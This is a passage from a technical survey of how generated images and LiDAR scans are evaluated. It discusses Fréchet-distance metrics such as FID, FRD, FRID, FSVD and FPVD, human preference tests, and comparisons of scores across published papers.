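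The voters preferred the trained version in all three families. For JiT, this meant preferring images made in one step to images made in 50. The improvement in FDr⁶ therefore reflected a real improvement in the images. The trained pMF-H did best of the three generators against photographs, but voters still chose the photographs more often, even though its FID of 0.77 was less than half that of the photographs.

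The panel was small, and each person cast about 170 votes on average. Votes from the same person are not independent, so the results depend more on individual tastes than the total of 2,929 suggests. A consistent preference in all three families is still reasonable evidence that training helped, but it is weaker evidence of the size of the remaining gap to real photographs. Panel members judged only fidelity, so their votes could not show whether training had reduced variety within a category.

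Every trained model in the human evaluation had used the combination of SigLIP2, Inception-v3 and MAE, so the evaluation did not directly test whether people disagree with FID as strongly as the sample sheets suggest. A vote between the copy of pMF-B with an FID of 0.81 and the one with 7.71 would have done so.

### Harder targets

In later work, Gao and colleagues try to make the target harder to exploit by adding a feature network that changes during training. The generator is trained to reduce the Fréchet distance on this network's features, while the network is trained to increase it, like a discriminator in a GAN. If the generator exploits a weakness in the current features, the network can learn new ones that expose it.

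The added network could also increase the distance without revealing any new difference between the images. For example, multiplying all its features by 10 would multiply the distance by 100. Gao and colleagues prevent this by rescaling the features so that those of the real images always have a variance of about 1 in every direction and no correlations. Without this step, JiT-B ended up with an FID of 10.69 instead of 0.79.

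To check the results, they report FDr³, the average over the three networks that training did not use (ConvNeXt-v2, DINOv2 and CLIP). For JiT-H, the original method lowered FDr⁶ by 65% but FDr³ by only 51%, from 9.07 to 4.44. By this measure, most of the gain was real, but it was smaller than FDr⁶ suggested. The added network reduced FDr³ further, to 2.93. For pMF-H it made little difference, lowering FDr³ from 2.69 to 2.50.

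The added network worked best when it started as a copy of Inception-v3, the network whose weaknesses Gao and colleagues had demonstrated. Adding a second copy of Inception-v3 that stayed fixed made the results worse. They conclude that the main problem is using a fixed network as the target, not the design of Inception-v3. Their evidence is automatic scores and sample images, and they did not use a panel of raters.

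Even with a better fixed network, a generator can score almost the same as real images and still make visible mistakes. In *Representation Distribution Matching for One-Step Visual Generation*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained pMF-H on DINOv2 alone, using MMD instead of the Fréchet distance. The sliced Wasserstein distance on DINOv2 features, again relative to validation photographs, fell from 1.81 to 1.01, almost exactly the score of real images. Some pictures, such as one of a lizard, became hard to tell from photographs, but a typewriter's keys were still implausibly arranged.

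Feng and colleagues then trained a generator on ten networks at once. They gave the most weight to the network that still showed the largest difference between generated and real images, and ignored those on which the generator already matched real photographs. They also avoided stale features by generating 5,120 new images for every update and computing the gradient in smaller portions. They evaluated models by averaging the relative sliced Wasserstein distance over 14 networks. Real photographs score 1 on this measure. The best model from Yang and colleagues scored 2.05, and Feng and colleagues' model scored 1.30. On the four networks not used in training, Yang and colleagues' model scored 1.98 and Feng and colleagues' scored 1.54, so the improvement was smaller but still substantial.

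They also compared images using PickScore, a model trained to predict which images people prefer. Their generator's images scored higher than those from Yang and colleagues' generator in 71.2% of matched pairs, and higher than real photographs in 63.6% of categories. The voters had preferred real photographs to the earlier model's images. Only another vote could show whether people prefer the new model's images to real photographs or whether PickScore is biased towards generated images.

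## FRD: the distance applied to LiDAR scans

The Fréchet formula needs only two sets of feature vectors, so it can compare data other than photographs. The Fréchet Range Distance (FRD) applies it to real and generated LiDAR scans. *Learning to Generate Realistic LiDAR Point Clouds* (Zyrianov, Zhu and Wang, 2022) introduced FRD along with LiDARGen, a diffusion model that generates scans of streets. In medical imaging, FRD stands for the Fréchet Radiomic Distance, a different measure computed from hand-designed image features.

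### Scans and range images

A LiDAR sensor sends out laser pulses and times their reflections to find the distance to the nearest surface in each direction. The KITTI-360 dataset contains 81,106 scans from nine long drives around Karlsruhe. Its sensor has 64 lasers at different vertical angles and spins to cover the whole surroundings. Each scan is a cloud of 3D points, and each point has a reflectance value that records how strongly the surface returned the light.

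A point cloud is an awkward input for a network designed for pictures, so LiDARGen first turns it into a range image. For a point with coordinates x, y and z, measured from the sensor, the conversion computes a distance and two angles:

d = √(x² + y² + z²), θ = arccos(z/d), φ = atan2(y, x)

The vertical angle θ determines the pixel's row, and the horizontal angle φ determines its column. The pixel stores the distance d and the reflectance. With 64 rows and 1,024 columns, each column covers about 0.35 degrees. A point at sensor height, 3 metres ahead and 4 metres to the left, has a distance of 5 metres and a horizontal angle of 53 degrees, so it falls about 151 columns from the column that faces straight ahead.

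LiDARGen stores the distance as log₂(d + 1)/6, which gives nearby objects a finer scale. Moving a surface from 5 to 6 metres changes the stored value about eight times as much as moving it from 50 to 51 metres. A realistic generator also has to reproduce the empty pixels left where the reflection was too weak or never came back, as often happens with glass.

Later work found two problems with the conversion, which Zyrianov and colleagues describe as losing no information. *R3DPA* (Sereyjol-Garros, Kirby and colleagues, 2026) points out that when several points fall into one pixel, only the closest is kept. *RangeLDM* (Hu, Zhang and Hu, 2024) notes that the lasers do not share a common origin, so assuming that they do puts some points in the wrong place. *RangeLDM* estimates the height and angle of each laser and uses these to correct the image.

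Researchers want generated scans because real ones are expensive and sometimes dangerous to collect. A 64-beam sensor cost over $50,000 when LiDARGen came out, and recording dangerous situations on real roads can be unethical. Sereyjol-Garros and colleagues add that sensors with different densities each need their own large dataset. Conventional simulators trace laser rays through a 3D model of a street, but someone has to build the model, and effects such as missing reflections are hard to simulate. A generator can learn both the streets and the missing reflections from real scans.

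### How LiDARGen's designers defined FRD

The computation follows the same outline as FID.

1. Convert all real and generated scans to range images.
2. Pass each image through RangeNet++, a network trained to label every point of a scan as road, car, building or another of 19 categories.
3. Choose 4,096 activations at random from the network's bottleneck, the layer where its first half has compressed the scan most. Use the same 4,096 for every scan, so that each entry of the feature vector keeps its meaning.
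4. Compute the mean and covariance of the real and the generated vectors, and apply the Fréchet formula.

FRD keeps the positions in the feature maps separate, whereas FID averages over them. One of FRD's 4,096 numbers might respond to a car ahead on the left, and another to a wall on the right. Zyrianov and colleagues wanted to preserve this information about location, but the complete feature map has too many entries for a covariance table, so they selected some of the entries at random.

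Hu and colleagues saw this effect when they gave their generator, RangeLDM, convolutions that join the left and right edges of the range image, which are neighbours in the real world. The network then treated all horizontal directions alike and produced streets that ran in arbitrary directions, and FRD rose from 1103.1 to 1797.2. When they added an input that marked the forward direction, FRD fell to 1074.9. A rotated street looks just as realistic on its own, but in most real scans the road runs ahead of the car, so the generated set no longer matched the real one. An average over all horizontal positions would have been much less sensitive to this rotation.

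The choice of network should also help, because RangeNet++ was trained on road scenes, whereas Inception was trained on ImageNet photographs, which often have little in common with the images being scored. The LiDARGen paper reports that RangeNet++ was trained on KITTI-360, but Nakashima and Kurazume (2023), in *LiDAR Data Synthesis with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, report that it was trained on SemanticKITTI, another driving dataset with a label for every point. SemanticKITTI is more likely, since LiDARGen's code downloads the weights the developers of RangeNet++ released.

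FRD uses reflectance as well as distance, so it covers more of the scan than a purely geometric measure. However, it cannot be computed for generators that produce only distances, so Nakashima and Kurazume could not report an FRD for three earlier GANs.

### Fewer scans than features

The covariance matrix for 4,096 features has about 8.4 million distinct entries, four times as many as FID's. Estimating it takes many scans. With 4,096 or fewer, the estimated matrix is singular, meaning it shows no variation in some directions of the feature space.

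As with the small batches of images discussed earlier, N feature vectors vary in at most N − 1 independent directions. With 4,096 or fewer scans, the measured covariance therefore lacks full rank, so it shows no variation in at least one direction. The formula still returns a number, so the problem can't be detected from the score alone.

The effect can be very large. In the simplified case used earlier for FID, with independent features of variance 1 and exact reference statistics, a direction with measured variance λ adds (√λ − 1)² to the distance, so each empty direction adds 1. With 1,000 generated scans, at least 3,097 directions are empty. The other 999 contain all the measured variance, about 4.1 each instead of 1, and add roughly another 1,050. A perfect generator would therefore score about 4,150 or more, slightly worse than the 4,096 for a useless generator whose scans all had exactly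 the average features.

With 10,000 scans, the approximation derived earlier for FID gives a perfect generator a score of about 420, so a substantial bias remains even though the deficiency is gone. These figures do not apply directly to published scores, because real features are correlated and have unequal variances, but they show why an FRD from 1,000 scans is not comparable to one from 10,000.

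Zyrianov and colleagues do not state how many scans they used for their FRD scores. Generating a batch of 36 took about 12 minutes, so even 4,097 scans would have taken about 23 hours on one graphics card. Nakashima and Kurazume compared 10,000 generated scans with all available real ones, so neither set has the deficiency. Sereyjol-Garros and colleagues use the same numbers of scans for their Fréchet distances. The real scans provide less information than the same number of independent scans would, because they come from only nine drives and consecutive scans show nearly the same street.

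Nakashima and Kurazume also rescored LiDARGen on a larger set of scans released by its designers. The FRD was 579.39, compared with 2040.1 in the original paper. More scans would lower the score, but this may not be the only reason for the drop, since LiDARGen's designers also released scans from a newer version of the model. The best version of their own diffusion model, R2DM, scored 153.73. Nakashima and Kurazume give no score for a sample of real scans, so it is unclear how much of the 153.73 is bias.

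The random choice of activations also makes FRD scores vary. vzyrianov's code release, *Learning to Generate Realistic LiDAR Point Clouds (LiDARGen)*, lists a second set of FRD scores for the scans used in the LiDARGen paper. LiDARGen scored 2116.2 instead of 2040.1, and the release attributes such differences to the random sampling. *Towards Realistic Scene Generation with LiDAR Diffusion Models* (2024) gives this instability as a reason for replacing FRD with a distance that averages the features.

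### The KITTI-360 scores and two human tests

Zyrianov and colleagues compared LiDARGen with three other generators on KITTI-360. LiDAR GAN and LiDAR VAE (a variational autoencoder) were early designs for LiDAR data, and Projected GAN was the image generator discussed earlier, adapted to range images. LiDAR GAN was at a disadvantage because its training did not converge at high resolution, so the researchers enlarged the small images it produced.

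They also ran a preference test. Five members of a student team together judged 600 pairs of pictures, choosing the more realistic picture in each pair. The two pictures showed point clouds from different generators, and participants could look at real scans for reference. Hu and colleagues later ran a similar test with 14 researchers experienced with LiDAR, comparing RangeLDM with the older generators.

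| Generator | FRD in the paper | FRD in the code release | Students who preferred LiDARGen | Researchers who preferred RangeLDM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiDAR GAN | 3003.8 | 3016.8 | 96.6% | 98.0% |
| LiDAR VAE | 2261.5 | 2298.7 | 97% | 98.8% |
| Projected GAN | 2117.2 | 2188.4 | 100% | 93.2% |
| LiDARGen | 2040.1 | 2116.2 | – | 90.2% |
| RangeLDM | 1074.9 | – | – | – |

The percentages are shares of the pairs in which the judges chose LiDARGen or RangeLDM over the generator in that row.

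LiDARGen had the best FRD and was also the students' first choice, but its FRD differed from Projected GAN's by only 3.6%. Since the formula gives a squared distance, the underlying distances differ by less than 2%. Yet the students chose LiDARGen over Projected GAN every time. LiDAR GAN had an FRD almost 50% higher than LiDARGen's but still won a few of its comparisons. The size of an FRD gap therefore did not indicate how clearly people would prefer one generator to another.

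LiDARGen's score changed by 76 points between the paper and the code release, almost as much as the 77-point gap between LiDARGen and Projected GAN. Projected GAN's score rose by 71 points at the same time, so the order stayed the same. A new choice of activations apparently shifts the scores of similar generators together, which makes comparisons within one run safer than comparisons between papers. But two runs are too few to show that the order would always hold.

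### What so small a panel can establish

Zyrianov and colleagues report a p-value below 0.0001 for their test. Such a calculation treats the 600 answers as independent, but they came from five people who judged about 120 pairs each. If each person is treated as a single observation, the two-sided p-value would be 1/16, or about 0.06, even if all five preferred LiDARGen.

The five people nearly always made the same choice, so they almost certainly noticed a real difference. Zyrianov and colleagues describe a plausible one, that Projected GAN produced reasonable detail nearby but obvious artifacts farther away. But a panel of five is too small to establish how common the preference would be among other viewers, or whether people with more experience would weigh the defects differently.

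Hu and colleagues' test suggests that the difference between LiDARGen and Projected GAN was smaller than a unanimous vote implies. Against RangeLDM, Projected GAN won 6.8% of its comparisons and LiDARGen won 9.8%. A standard model of paired comparisons gives each generator a single strength and sets the odds of winning by the ratio of the two strengths. The odds of beating RangeLDM were 0.073 for Projected GAN and 0.109 for LiDARGen, so the model predicts that LiDARGen would beat Projected GAN only about 60% of the time. This estimate is rough, because both generators lost nearly all of their comparisons with RangeLDM and the judges may have rejected them for different reasons. Still, it fits the small gap in FRD much better than the students' 100% does.

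The researchers' preferences also followed FRD more closely overall. Only LiDAR GAN and LiDAR VAE were in the opposite order, and their percentages differed by less than one point. As with FID, there is better evidence that FRD can detect large differences than that it can rank similar generators.

Both panels saw only pictures of the scans. A picture of a point cloud depends on the viewpoint, the colours and the size of the dots. Distant surfaces may shrink to a few pixels, and errors in measured distance can be invisible from some angles. A self-driving system works with the coordinates, so those errors may affect it.

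A preference for one generator also does not mean its scans would pass as real. Zyrianov and colleagues write that LiDARGen's scans could not yet fool experienced LiDAR researchers, partly because walls were less straight than in real scans and distant geometry was poor. The panels could not judge variety either, because they saw one scan from each generator at a time.

### People and an overhead map on nuScenes

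The disagreement was larger on nuScenes, a dataset recorded in Boston and Singapore with a 32-beam sensor. Four people took part in another preference test and favoured LiDARGen in 89% of cases. An MMD computed from an overhead view put it last:

| Generator | Overhead MMD on nuScenes |
|---|---|
| Projected GAN | 0.00006 |
| LiDAR VAE | 0.0011 |
| LiDARGen | 0.0020 |

A lower MMD is better, and LiDARGen's was more than 30 times Projected GAN's. To compute the MMD, Zyrianov and colleagues divided the ground around the car into a grid of 50 by 50 cells, counted the points in each cell and compared the resulting maps using a Gaussian kernel. They noticed that LiDARGen placed too many points close to the sensor, and left this shrinking effect for later study. Hu and colleagues also ran LiDARGen on nuScenes and got almost the same MMD, 0.0019, so the poor score was not due to chance in a single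 run.

The human judgments and the MMD may both have been accurate. Viewers look for recognizable cars, straight walls and clean scan lines, and they can't easily tell that a scene is too compact when the picture has no scale. The overhead map records the points' horizontal positions but not their heights. A generator could therefore get a perfect score by putting the correct number of points in every cell, even if their heights were so wrong that its cars and walls were unrecognizable.

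The use determines which judgement matters. If engineers train a car detector on scans with too few distant points, it will get little training on distant cars, however realistic the nearby ones look. Viewers' preference is more relevant for a demonstration on a screen. The nuScenes test provides no evidence about FRD, which Zyrianov and colleagues reported only for KITTI-360. Later papers, including *DriveLiDAR4D* (2025), have used FRD on both datasets.

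### The effect of the range projection

Preparing the data differently can change FRD more than replacing the generator does. When Hu and colleagues trained LiDARGen on their corrected range images, its FRD fell 29%, from 2040.1 to 1453.1, and its overhead MMD fell from 0.000387 to 0.000141. The lower MMD suggests that LiDARGen learned better geometry from the cleaner images. But Hu and colleagues presumably corrected the reference scans too. If so, the two FRD scores have different references, and the 29% overstates or understates the gain by an unknown amount.

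Published FRD scores therefore need the same precautions as FID. On KITTI-360, LiDARGen scored 579.39 in the R2DM paper but 2040.1 in the RangeLDM paper, so R2DM's score of 153.73 and RangeLDM's 1074.9 are not directly comparable. R2DM still does better relative to LiDARGen, with 27% of its score compared with 53% for RangeLDM, but even these ratios depend on how much bias each score contains.

### Do learned features suit LiDAR data?

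Early support for FID came from tests in which the score rose as photographs became more damaged. Nakashima, Iwashita and Kurazume (2023) ran similar tests on LiDAR scans in *Generative Range Imaging for Learning Scene Priors of 3D LiDAR Data*. They used PointNet instead of RangeNet++, so their results support the general approach more than FRD itself.

A feature-based distance was needed because comparing large point clouds directly is too slow. The earth mover's distance, a common measure, finds the way to move the points of one cloud onto those of another with the least total movement. Its computation time grows with the cube of the number of points. The LiDAR scans had up to 32,768 points, 16 times the usual 2,048, so each comparison would have taken about 4,096 times as long. PointNet can turn a cloud of any size into a short feature vector.

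PointNet was trained on computer models of single objects, with points spread evenly over the surface. A LiDAR scan instead shows a whole scene from one position, with dense points nearby and sparse ones far away. Nakashima and colleagues therefore tested the metrics by adding increasing amounts of Gaussian noise to real scans from KITTI, an older driving dataset, and comparing them with the clean originals. Both the Fréchet distance and the squared MMD rose with the noise.

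The supplement to the 2022 version of *Generative Range Imaging for Learning Scene Priors of 3D LiDAR Data* covers six disturbances: two kinds of Gaussian noise, enlarging the coordinates, rotating the scan about the vertical axis, and shifting it in either horizontal direction. It also repeats the tests with a PointNet that has random weights. A network's structure alone can pass on changes in its input and raise the distance, so this comparison helps separate that effect from what the network learned. With the trained weights, both distances reflected the disturbances, though they were more sensitive to some than to others. The paper concludes that both are suitable for evaluating LiDAR generators.

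The tests don't fully support that conclusion. They show that the distances respond to simple geometric damage, which any useful measure should do. Inception features passed similar tests in 2017 but later gave better scores to images with misplaced patches of texture. A comparable test for LiDAR would give a car the wrong shape or bend a wall without changing the point density. The disturbances also included rotations and shifts, which don't make a scan less realistic, and nobody judged how bad any of the damage looked.

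On scans reduced to 2,048 points, the Fréchet distance and MMD ranked all five generators in the same order. The Fréchet distances ranged from 96.11 to 3629.36.

Fréchet distances computed on different features can rank the same models differently. Nakashima and Kurazume scored several versions of their diffusion model with both FRD and the Fréchet distance on PointNet features. Storing each point's distance d as 1/d instead of as its logarithm improved FRD from 202.40 to 188.84 but worsened the PointNet distance from 7.11 to 19.66. FRD uses range images and includes reflectance, while PointNet uses only the 3D points, so each metric may reflect a real change that the other doesn't measure. The final version of the model scored best on both.

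Another, more direct reason to doubt RangeNet++ is that Sereyjol-Garros and colleagues found it failed to segment KITTI-360 scans. They also found that a later Fréchet distance based on the network gave unrealistically good scores to scans with corrupted geometry. They attribute this to the network's training on SemanticKITTI range images, which were twice as wide as those from KITTI-360. LiDARGen's code loads a version of RangeNet++ labelled "1024", the width of a KITTI-360 range image, so FRD may avoid this mismatch. Running that version on KITTI-360 scans and checking the labels it predicts would settle the question.

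## Later Fréchet distances for point clouds

FRD depends on a random choice of activations and needs thousands of scans. Ran, Guizilini and Wang proposed three alternatives in *Towards Realistic Scene Generation with LiDAR Diffusion Models* (2024), which also introduced their generator, LiDM. All three use the Fréchet formula, one on features of a range image, one on features of a grid of small cubes, and one on features of cubes and single points together.

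### FRID, FSVD and FPVD

Each distance uses a network trained to label the points in driving scans. This network produces features for every part of a scan, so each distance first averages them in a fixed way.

- The Fréchet Range Image Distance (FRID) uses RangeNet++, whose last layer gives 32 numbers for each of the 64 by 1,024 pixels. FRID averages them within 16 horizontal bands, each four rows high, which makes 512 features.
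- The Fréchet Sparse Volume Distance (FSVD) uses MinkowskiNet, which divides space into small cubes, called voxels, and processes only those that contain points. FSVD splits the ground around the sensor into 16 rings and averages the features of the occupied voxels in each, which makes 1,536 features.
- The Fréchet Point-based Volume Distance (FPVD) uses SPVCNN, which processes single points alongside the voxels and so keeps detail smaller than a voxel. It averages over the same rings and also has 1,536 features.

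The bands and rings roughly separate near surfaces from distant ones. The lower rows of a range image show the road beside the car, while the upper rows mostly show distant surfaces.

FRID is easy to confuse with FRD, since both apply RangeNet++ to range images. FRD takes 4,096 random activations from the middle of the network and keeps their positions, whereas FRID averages the final output over all directions around the car. Because FRID selects nothing at random, it gives the same score every time for the same scans. It needs only 513 scans to avoid a singular covariance matrix, compared with 4,097 for FRD and 1,537 for the other two. But the averaging loses information, including the direction of the street, which had a large effect on RangeLDM's FRD.

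The three distances have different scales. On KITTI-360, Ran and colleagues scored pure noise at 3277 by FRID, 497.1 by FSVD and 336.2 by FPVD. The distances can also rank scans differently, even very bad ones. When LiDARGen ran for 50 steps instead of 1,160, its FRID of 2051 was better than that of noise, but its FPVD of 400.7 was worse. LiDAR VAE and a latent diffusion model, which works on compressed range images, had almost the same FRID (199.1 and 199.5), but the latent diffusion model had a much better FPVD, 61.9 against 105.8.

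### Errors that a range image hides

Ran and colleagues warned that compressing range images can blur the boundary between an object and its background. The blur is imperceptible in the range image but can produce unreasonable objects in 3D. They also compressed real KITTI-360 scans with their own network, rebuilt them and measured their distance from the originals. FRID was 2.5, less than 0.1% of its score for pure noise. FSVD was 16.9 and FPVD was 15.8, which are 3% to 5% of their scores for pure noise.

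Liu, Zhang and colleagues try to repair such errors in *L3DR*, a 2026 conference paper. The first kind is depth bleeding. Suppose a car stands 10 metres from the sensor, with a wall behind it at 30 metres. If the generator gives the pixels along the car's edge a value of 20 metres, the range image shows a thin line of intermediate values, like a soft edge in a photograph. In 3D, those pixels become points in empty space, 10 metres behind the car and 10 metres in front of the wall, whereas neighbouring columns of the range image are only about 6 centimetres apart at the car's distance.

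The second kind is wavy walls. In a range image, the value of a flat wall changes with the angle of the ray. If the wall is 10 metres away at its nearest point, a horizontal ray at an angle α from that direction travels 10/cos α metres, which is 11.5 metres at 30 degrees and 20 metres at 60. The generator has to reproduce this curve exactly, because every error moves a point towards or away from the sensor. An error that varies by 20 centimetres along the wall makes it ripple, but 20 centimetres is less than one shade in a picture that shows distances up to 80 metres in 256 shades of grey.

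*L3DR* includes a demonstration that adds random noise to the distances in a real scan. When the noise has a standard deviation of 5 metres, the range image is still readable, but the point cloud is unrecognizable. At 0.2 metres, the noise is almost invisible in the range image but obvious in the point cloud.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues also offer a proof that a diffusion model working on range images can't produce arbitrarily sharp edges. The proof shows only that some finite limit exists, and that limit could be far above the jumps in real scans. Their measurements of range differences of 0.3 to 10 metres between neighbouring pixels are more informative. Large jumps were rarer in LiDM's scans than in real ones.

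### Which distances register the repair

L3DR corrects the generator's output and leaves the generator unchanged. LiDM first generates scans from the labels of real ones, so that each generated scan has a real counterpart showing nearly the same scene. A 3D network then learns how far each generated point should move along its laser ray. Some generated walls stand in a different place from the real ones, and the network should not learn to move them. The penalty for an error x is therefore 1 − exp(−x²/2ν²), which levels off when the error is large. With ν = 0.5, the penalty is about 0.02 for an error of 10 centimetres and about 1 for an error of either 2 or 5 metres.

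The table shows the scores before and after the correction. In the last three rows the correcting network also received the labels.

| Generated scans | FSVD before | FSVD after | FPVD before | FPVD after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiDM, KITTI-360 | 38.8 | 35.8 | 29.0 | 26.1 |
| R2DM, KITTI-360 | 36.8 | 35.9 | 30.9 | 28.2 |
| LiDM from camera images, KITTI-360 | 32.5 | 33.6 | 25.8 | 24.9 |
| LiDM from labels, SemanticKITTI | 20.2 | 20.4 | 17.7 | 15.0 |
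| LiDM from labels, SemanticKITTI | 20.2 | 15.8 | 17.7 | 12.9 |
| LiDM from labels, nuScenes | 86.6 | 81.3 | 74.8 | 67.0 |
| LiDM from labels, Waymo | 21.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 | 20.3 |

FPVD fell in all seven tests, by between 3% and 27%. FSVD fell in five and rose slightly in two, probably because many corrections move a point by less than the width of a voxel. SPVCNN can detect such small shifts because it also processes individual points, while MinkowskiNet mostly can't. Liu, Zhang and colleagues did not report FRID or FRD, so we don't know how much of the repair a range-image distance would reflect, though the rebuilt scans suggest that FRID would reflect little.

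The scores before correction are uncertain. Ran and colleagues had earlier reported an FSVD of 53.7 and an FPVD of 42.7 for LiDM on KITTI-360, compared with 38.8 and 29.0 in the table. These differences are larger than any gain from the correction there. Comparing scores before and after correction is safer because one group computed both.

*L3DR* also reports more direct measurements for scans generated from KITTI labels. The error at edges, meaning pixels where the real depth jumps by at least half a metre, fell only from 2.95 to 2.85. A measure of how much small patches of surface deviate from a plane rose from 0.028 to 0.032, closer to the 0.051 of real scans. Real scans score highest because they contain many sharp corners and other complicated shapes, so the increase is an improvement in realism but does not show that walls became flatter.

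A faster version of the SemanticKITTI test gives better evidence that the correction has to happen in 3D. Before correction, LiDM had an FSVD of 18.3 and an FPVD of 15.3. The 3D network lowered them to 16.4 and 12.1, while a similar network working on the range image raised them to 19.2 and 16.4. Training the 3D network with ordinary squared error gave even worse scores, 26.3 and 25.1. But this version had the best minimum matching distance, another common score, which compares each scan seen from above with its closest match in the other set. Squared error trains a network to place an uncertain point at the average of its possible positions. At the edge of a car, that average can lie in the empty space behind the car.

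### When FRID and the 3D distances disagree

*SG-LDM* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) generates scans from labels without first compressing the range images. On SemanticKITTI, FRID, FSVD and FPVD all rank its generator first, followed by LiDM, then the latent diffusion model, then LiDARGen. The size of its lead over LiDM depends on the metric, with FRID 81% lower, FPVD 55% lower and FSVD 48% lower.

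The agreement did not hold when they compared versions of their own generator. Its guidance combines predictions made with and without labels, so it has to train on some scans without their labels. An additional training objective, called alignment, teaches it to recognize what those scans contain.

| Version of SG-LDM | FRID | FSVD | FPVD |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 9.4 | 10.8 | 9.3 |
| Guidance without alignment | 10.4 | 32.1 | 24.7 |
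| Guidance with alignment, 20% of labels hidden | 4.4 | 10.5 | 7.9 |
| Guidance with alignment, 50% of labels hidden | 14.5 | 9.5 | 7.8 |

Adding guidance without alignment tripled FSVD but raised FRID by only a tenth. FRID more than tripled when 50% of the labels were hidden instead of 20%, while both 3D distances improved slightly. The choice between these two versions therefore depends on which distance is used.

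*SG-LDM* treats FRID as the main measure because FRID ignores regions outside the range image, where the data are less controlled, and notes that noisy points affect FPVD more. This choice is reasonable for judging range images, but it is less suitable for people who will use the 3D coordinates, since they have to deal with the noisy points. SG-LDM also had its largest lead on FRID.

On SemanticKITTI, SG-LDM has an FSVD of 10.5 and an FPVD of 7.9, well below the 15.8 and 12.9 that LiDM reaches after L3DR's best correction. The comparison is probably fair, because both papers used the same validation data and list identical scores for the three older generators. Avoiding compression, as SG-LDM does, may therefore reduce the 3D distances more than repairing the scans afterwards. On KITTI-360, R2DM, which also avoids compression, gained less from the correction than LiDM did. But the correcting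 network was trained only on LiDM's errors, which could also explain that difference.

### The Fréchet Point Cloud Distance

The Fréchet Point Cloud Distance (FPD) is older and measures single objects. Shu, Park and Kwon (2019) introduced it in *3D Point Cloud Generative Adversarial Network Based on Tree Structured Graph Convolutions* to evaluate tree-GAN, which generates chairs, aeroplanes and other shapes made of 2,048 points. They trained the classifier PointNet on 16 kinds of object from ShapeNet, a collection of 3D models, until it was 98% accurate, then applied the Fréchet formula to 1,808 of its features. Tree-GAN scored 0.809 on chairs and an earlier GAN scored 1.860, while real shapes scored almost zero.

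LiDAR papers also use the name FPD for a Fréchet distance on PointNet features of whole street scans, where typical values range from about 5 to 90. An FPD of 0.8 for a chair generator and 6 for a street generator does not mean the chair generator is better, because street scans contain many more points, spread unevenly over a whole scene, and the distance depends on how much the real data vary. Even within the 2019 paper, tree-GAN scored 0.439 on aeroplanes and 3.600 on all 16 kinds of object together.

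*OLiDM* (2024) lists FPD among its measures for a generator that also makes single LiDAR objects, such as cars, and interprets a lower FPD as a sign of higher diversity. A lower FPD alone isn't enough to show this, because FPD, like FID, also responds to fidelity.

### The same generators in two papers

*WeatherGen* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) and *OmniLiDAR* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) each introduce a generator of the same name and compare generators on KITTI-360 using 10,000 generated scans.

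| Generator | FRD in *WeatherGen* | FPD in *WeatherGen* | FRD in *OmniLiDAR* | FPD in *OmniLiDAR* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiDARGen | 579.39 | 90.29 | 579.39 | 90.29 |
| LiDM | 334.55 | 34.36 | 334.55 | 34.36 |
| Text2LiDAR | 164.16 | 4.81 | 425.90 | 11.39 |
| R2DM | 149.66 | 6.24 | 179.43 | 6.99 |
| WeatherGen | 138.62 | 6.15 | 160.20 | 6.91 |
| OmniLiDAR | – | – | 158.13 | 6.89 |

In the earlier paper, Text2LiDAR, a generator that takes text prompts, ranked first by FPD but third by FRD. In the later paper it ranked fourth by FPD and fifth by FRD, and its FRD was 2.6 times as high. Both papers used the same dataset and number of generated scans, so the difference must come from something else, such as the trained model or the generation settings. R2DM's FRD also rose by 20%. Since a second measurement can change a score this much, OmniLiDAR's lead over WeatherGen, 1.3% by FRD and 0.3%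 by FPD, is too small to mean much.

LiDM's rank also depends on which Fréchet distance is used. R2DM scores much better than LiDM in this table, but the two were close in L3DR's results on KITTI-360, where R2DM was better by FSVD and LiDM by FPVD. Part of the reason is that LiDM does not generate reflectance, so Wu and colleagues substituted depth when computing its FRD.

The abbreviation MMD is also ambiguous. Wu and colleagues use it for minimum matching distance, while Liu, Yang and colleagues use it for maximum mean discrepancy, yet both list the same value for LiDARGen.

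### Eight kinds of scan, four distances

Liu, Yang and colleagues also computed FRD, FRID, FSVD and FPVD for eight kinds of scan. Three were clear-weather scans from a car, a drone and a four-legged robot. They made the other five from the car scans by simulating fog, snow, rain or wet ground, or by removing half the laser beams. They trained a separate copy of each older generator for each kind of scan.

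WeatherGen ranked first, R2DM second and Text2LiDAR last by all four distances on seven of the eight sets. On the eighth, wet ground, R2DM had a marginally lower FRID than WeatherGen (6.07 against 6.31). The distances therefore give similar rankings for generators that differ a lot. When OmniLiDAR was added to the comparison on foggy scans, it scored better than WeatherGen on the two range-image distances (an FRID of 7.21 against 8.80) but worse on the two 3D distances (an FSVD of 13.40 against 12.12).

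The FRD scores are less informative than they look. Each set has only 2,000 generated scans, so the measured covariance of FRD's 4,096 features is singular. On clear car scans, Text2LiDAR's FRD was only 3% higher than R2DM's (456.38 and 443.31), although its FRID was almost four times as high. A set of 2,000 real scans might also get an FRD of around 400. Wu and colleagues computed FRD from only 200 scans for each type of weather and got scores between 1,240 and 2,110.

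### Checks by training other networks

No published study appears to compare FRID, FSVD or FPVD with human judgements. Several papers instead add generated scans to another network's training data and test that network on real or realistically damaged scans. This measures the generated scans' usefulness more than their realism, but it does not depend on the Fréchet formula.

Liu, Yang and colleagues trained MinkUNet, which labels the points of a scan, with 1% of SemanticKITTI's real scans plus 10,000 generated ones. Without generated scans, the average overlap between predicted and true labels was 40.4%. Scans from LiDARGen lowered this to 36.1% and those from Text2LiDAR left it at 40.2%, while R2DM raised it to 53.4%, WeatherGen to 55.1% and OmniLiDAR to 59.5%. The generators are in the same order by FRD and FPD in their KITTI-360 table. This agreement supports both distances for large differences,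 but R2DM, WeatherGen and OmniLiDAR had almost the same FPD even though their overlap scores differed by up to six percentage points.

The order held up less well when they added generated fog or wet ground to the full set of clear scans and tested the network on damaged ones. FSVD and FPVD gave the same order in both cases.

| Generator | FRID, fog | FPVD, fog | Overlap in fog | FRID, wet ground | FPVD, wet ground | Overlap on wet ground |
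|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 56.1% | – | – | 55.3% |
| Text2LiDAR | 151.42 | 65.67 | 55.7% | 58.12 | 124.61 | 60.4% |
| R2DM | 11.56 | 20.67 | 58.2% | 6.07 | 13.42 | 60.0% |
| WeatherGen | 8.80 | 14.76 | 57.0% | 6.31 | 11.11 | 60.0% |

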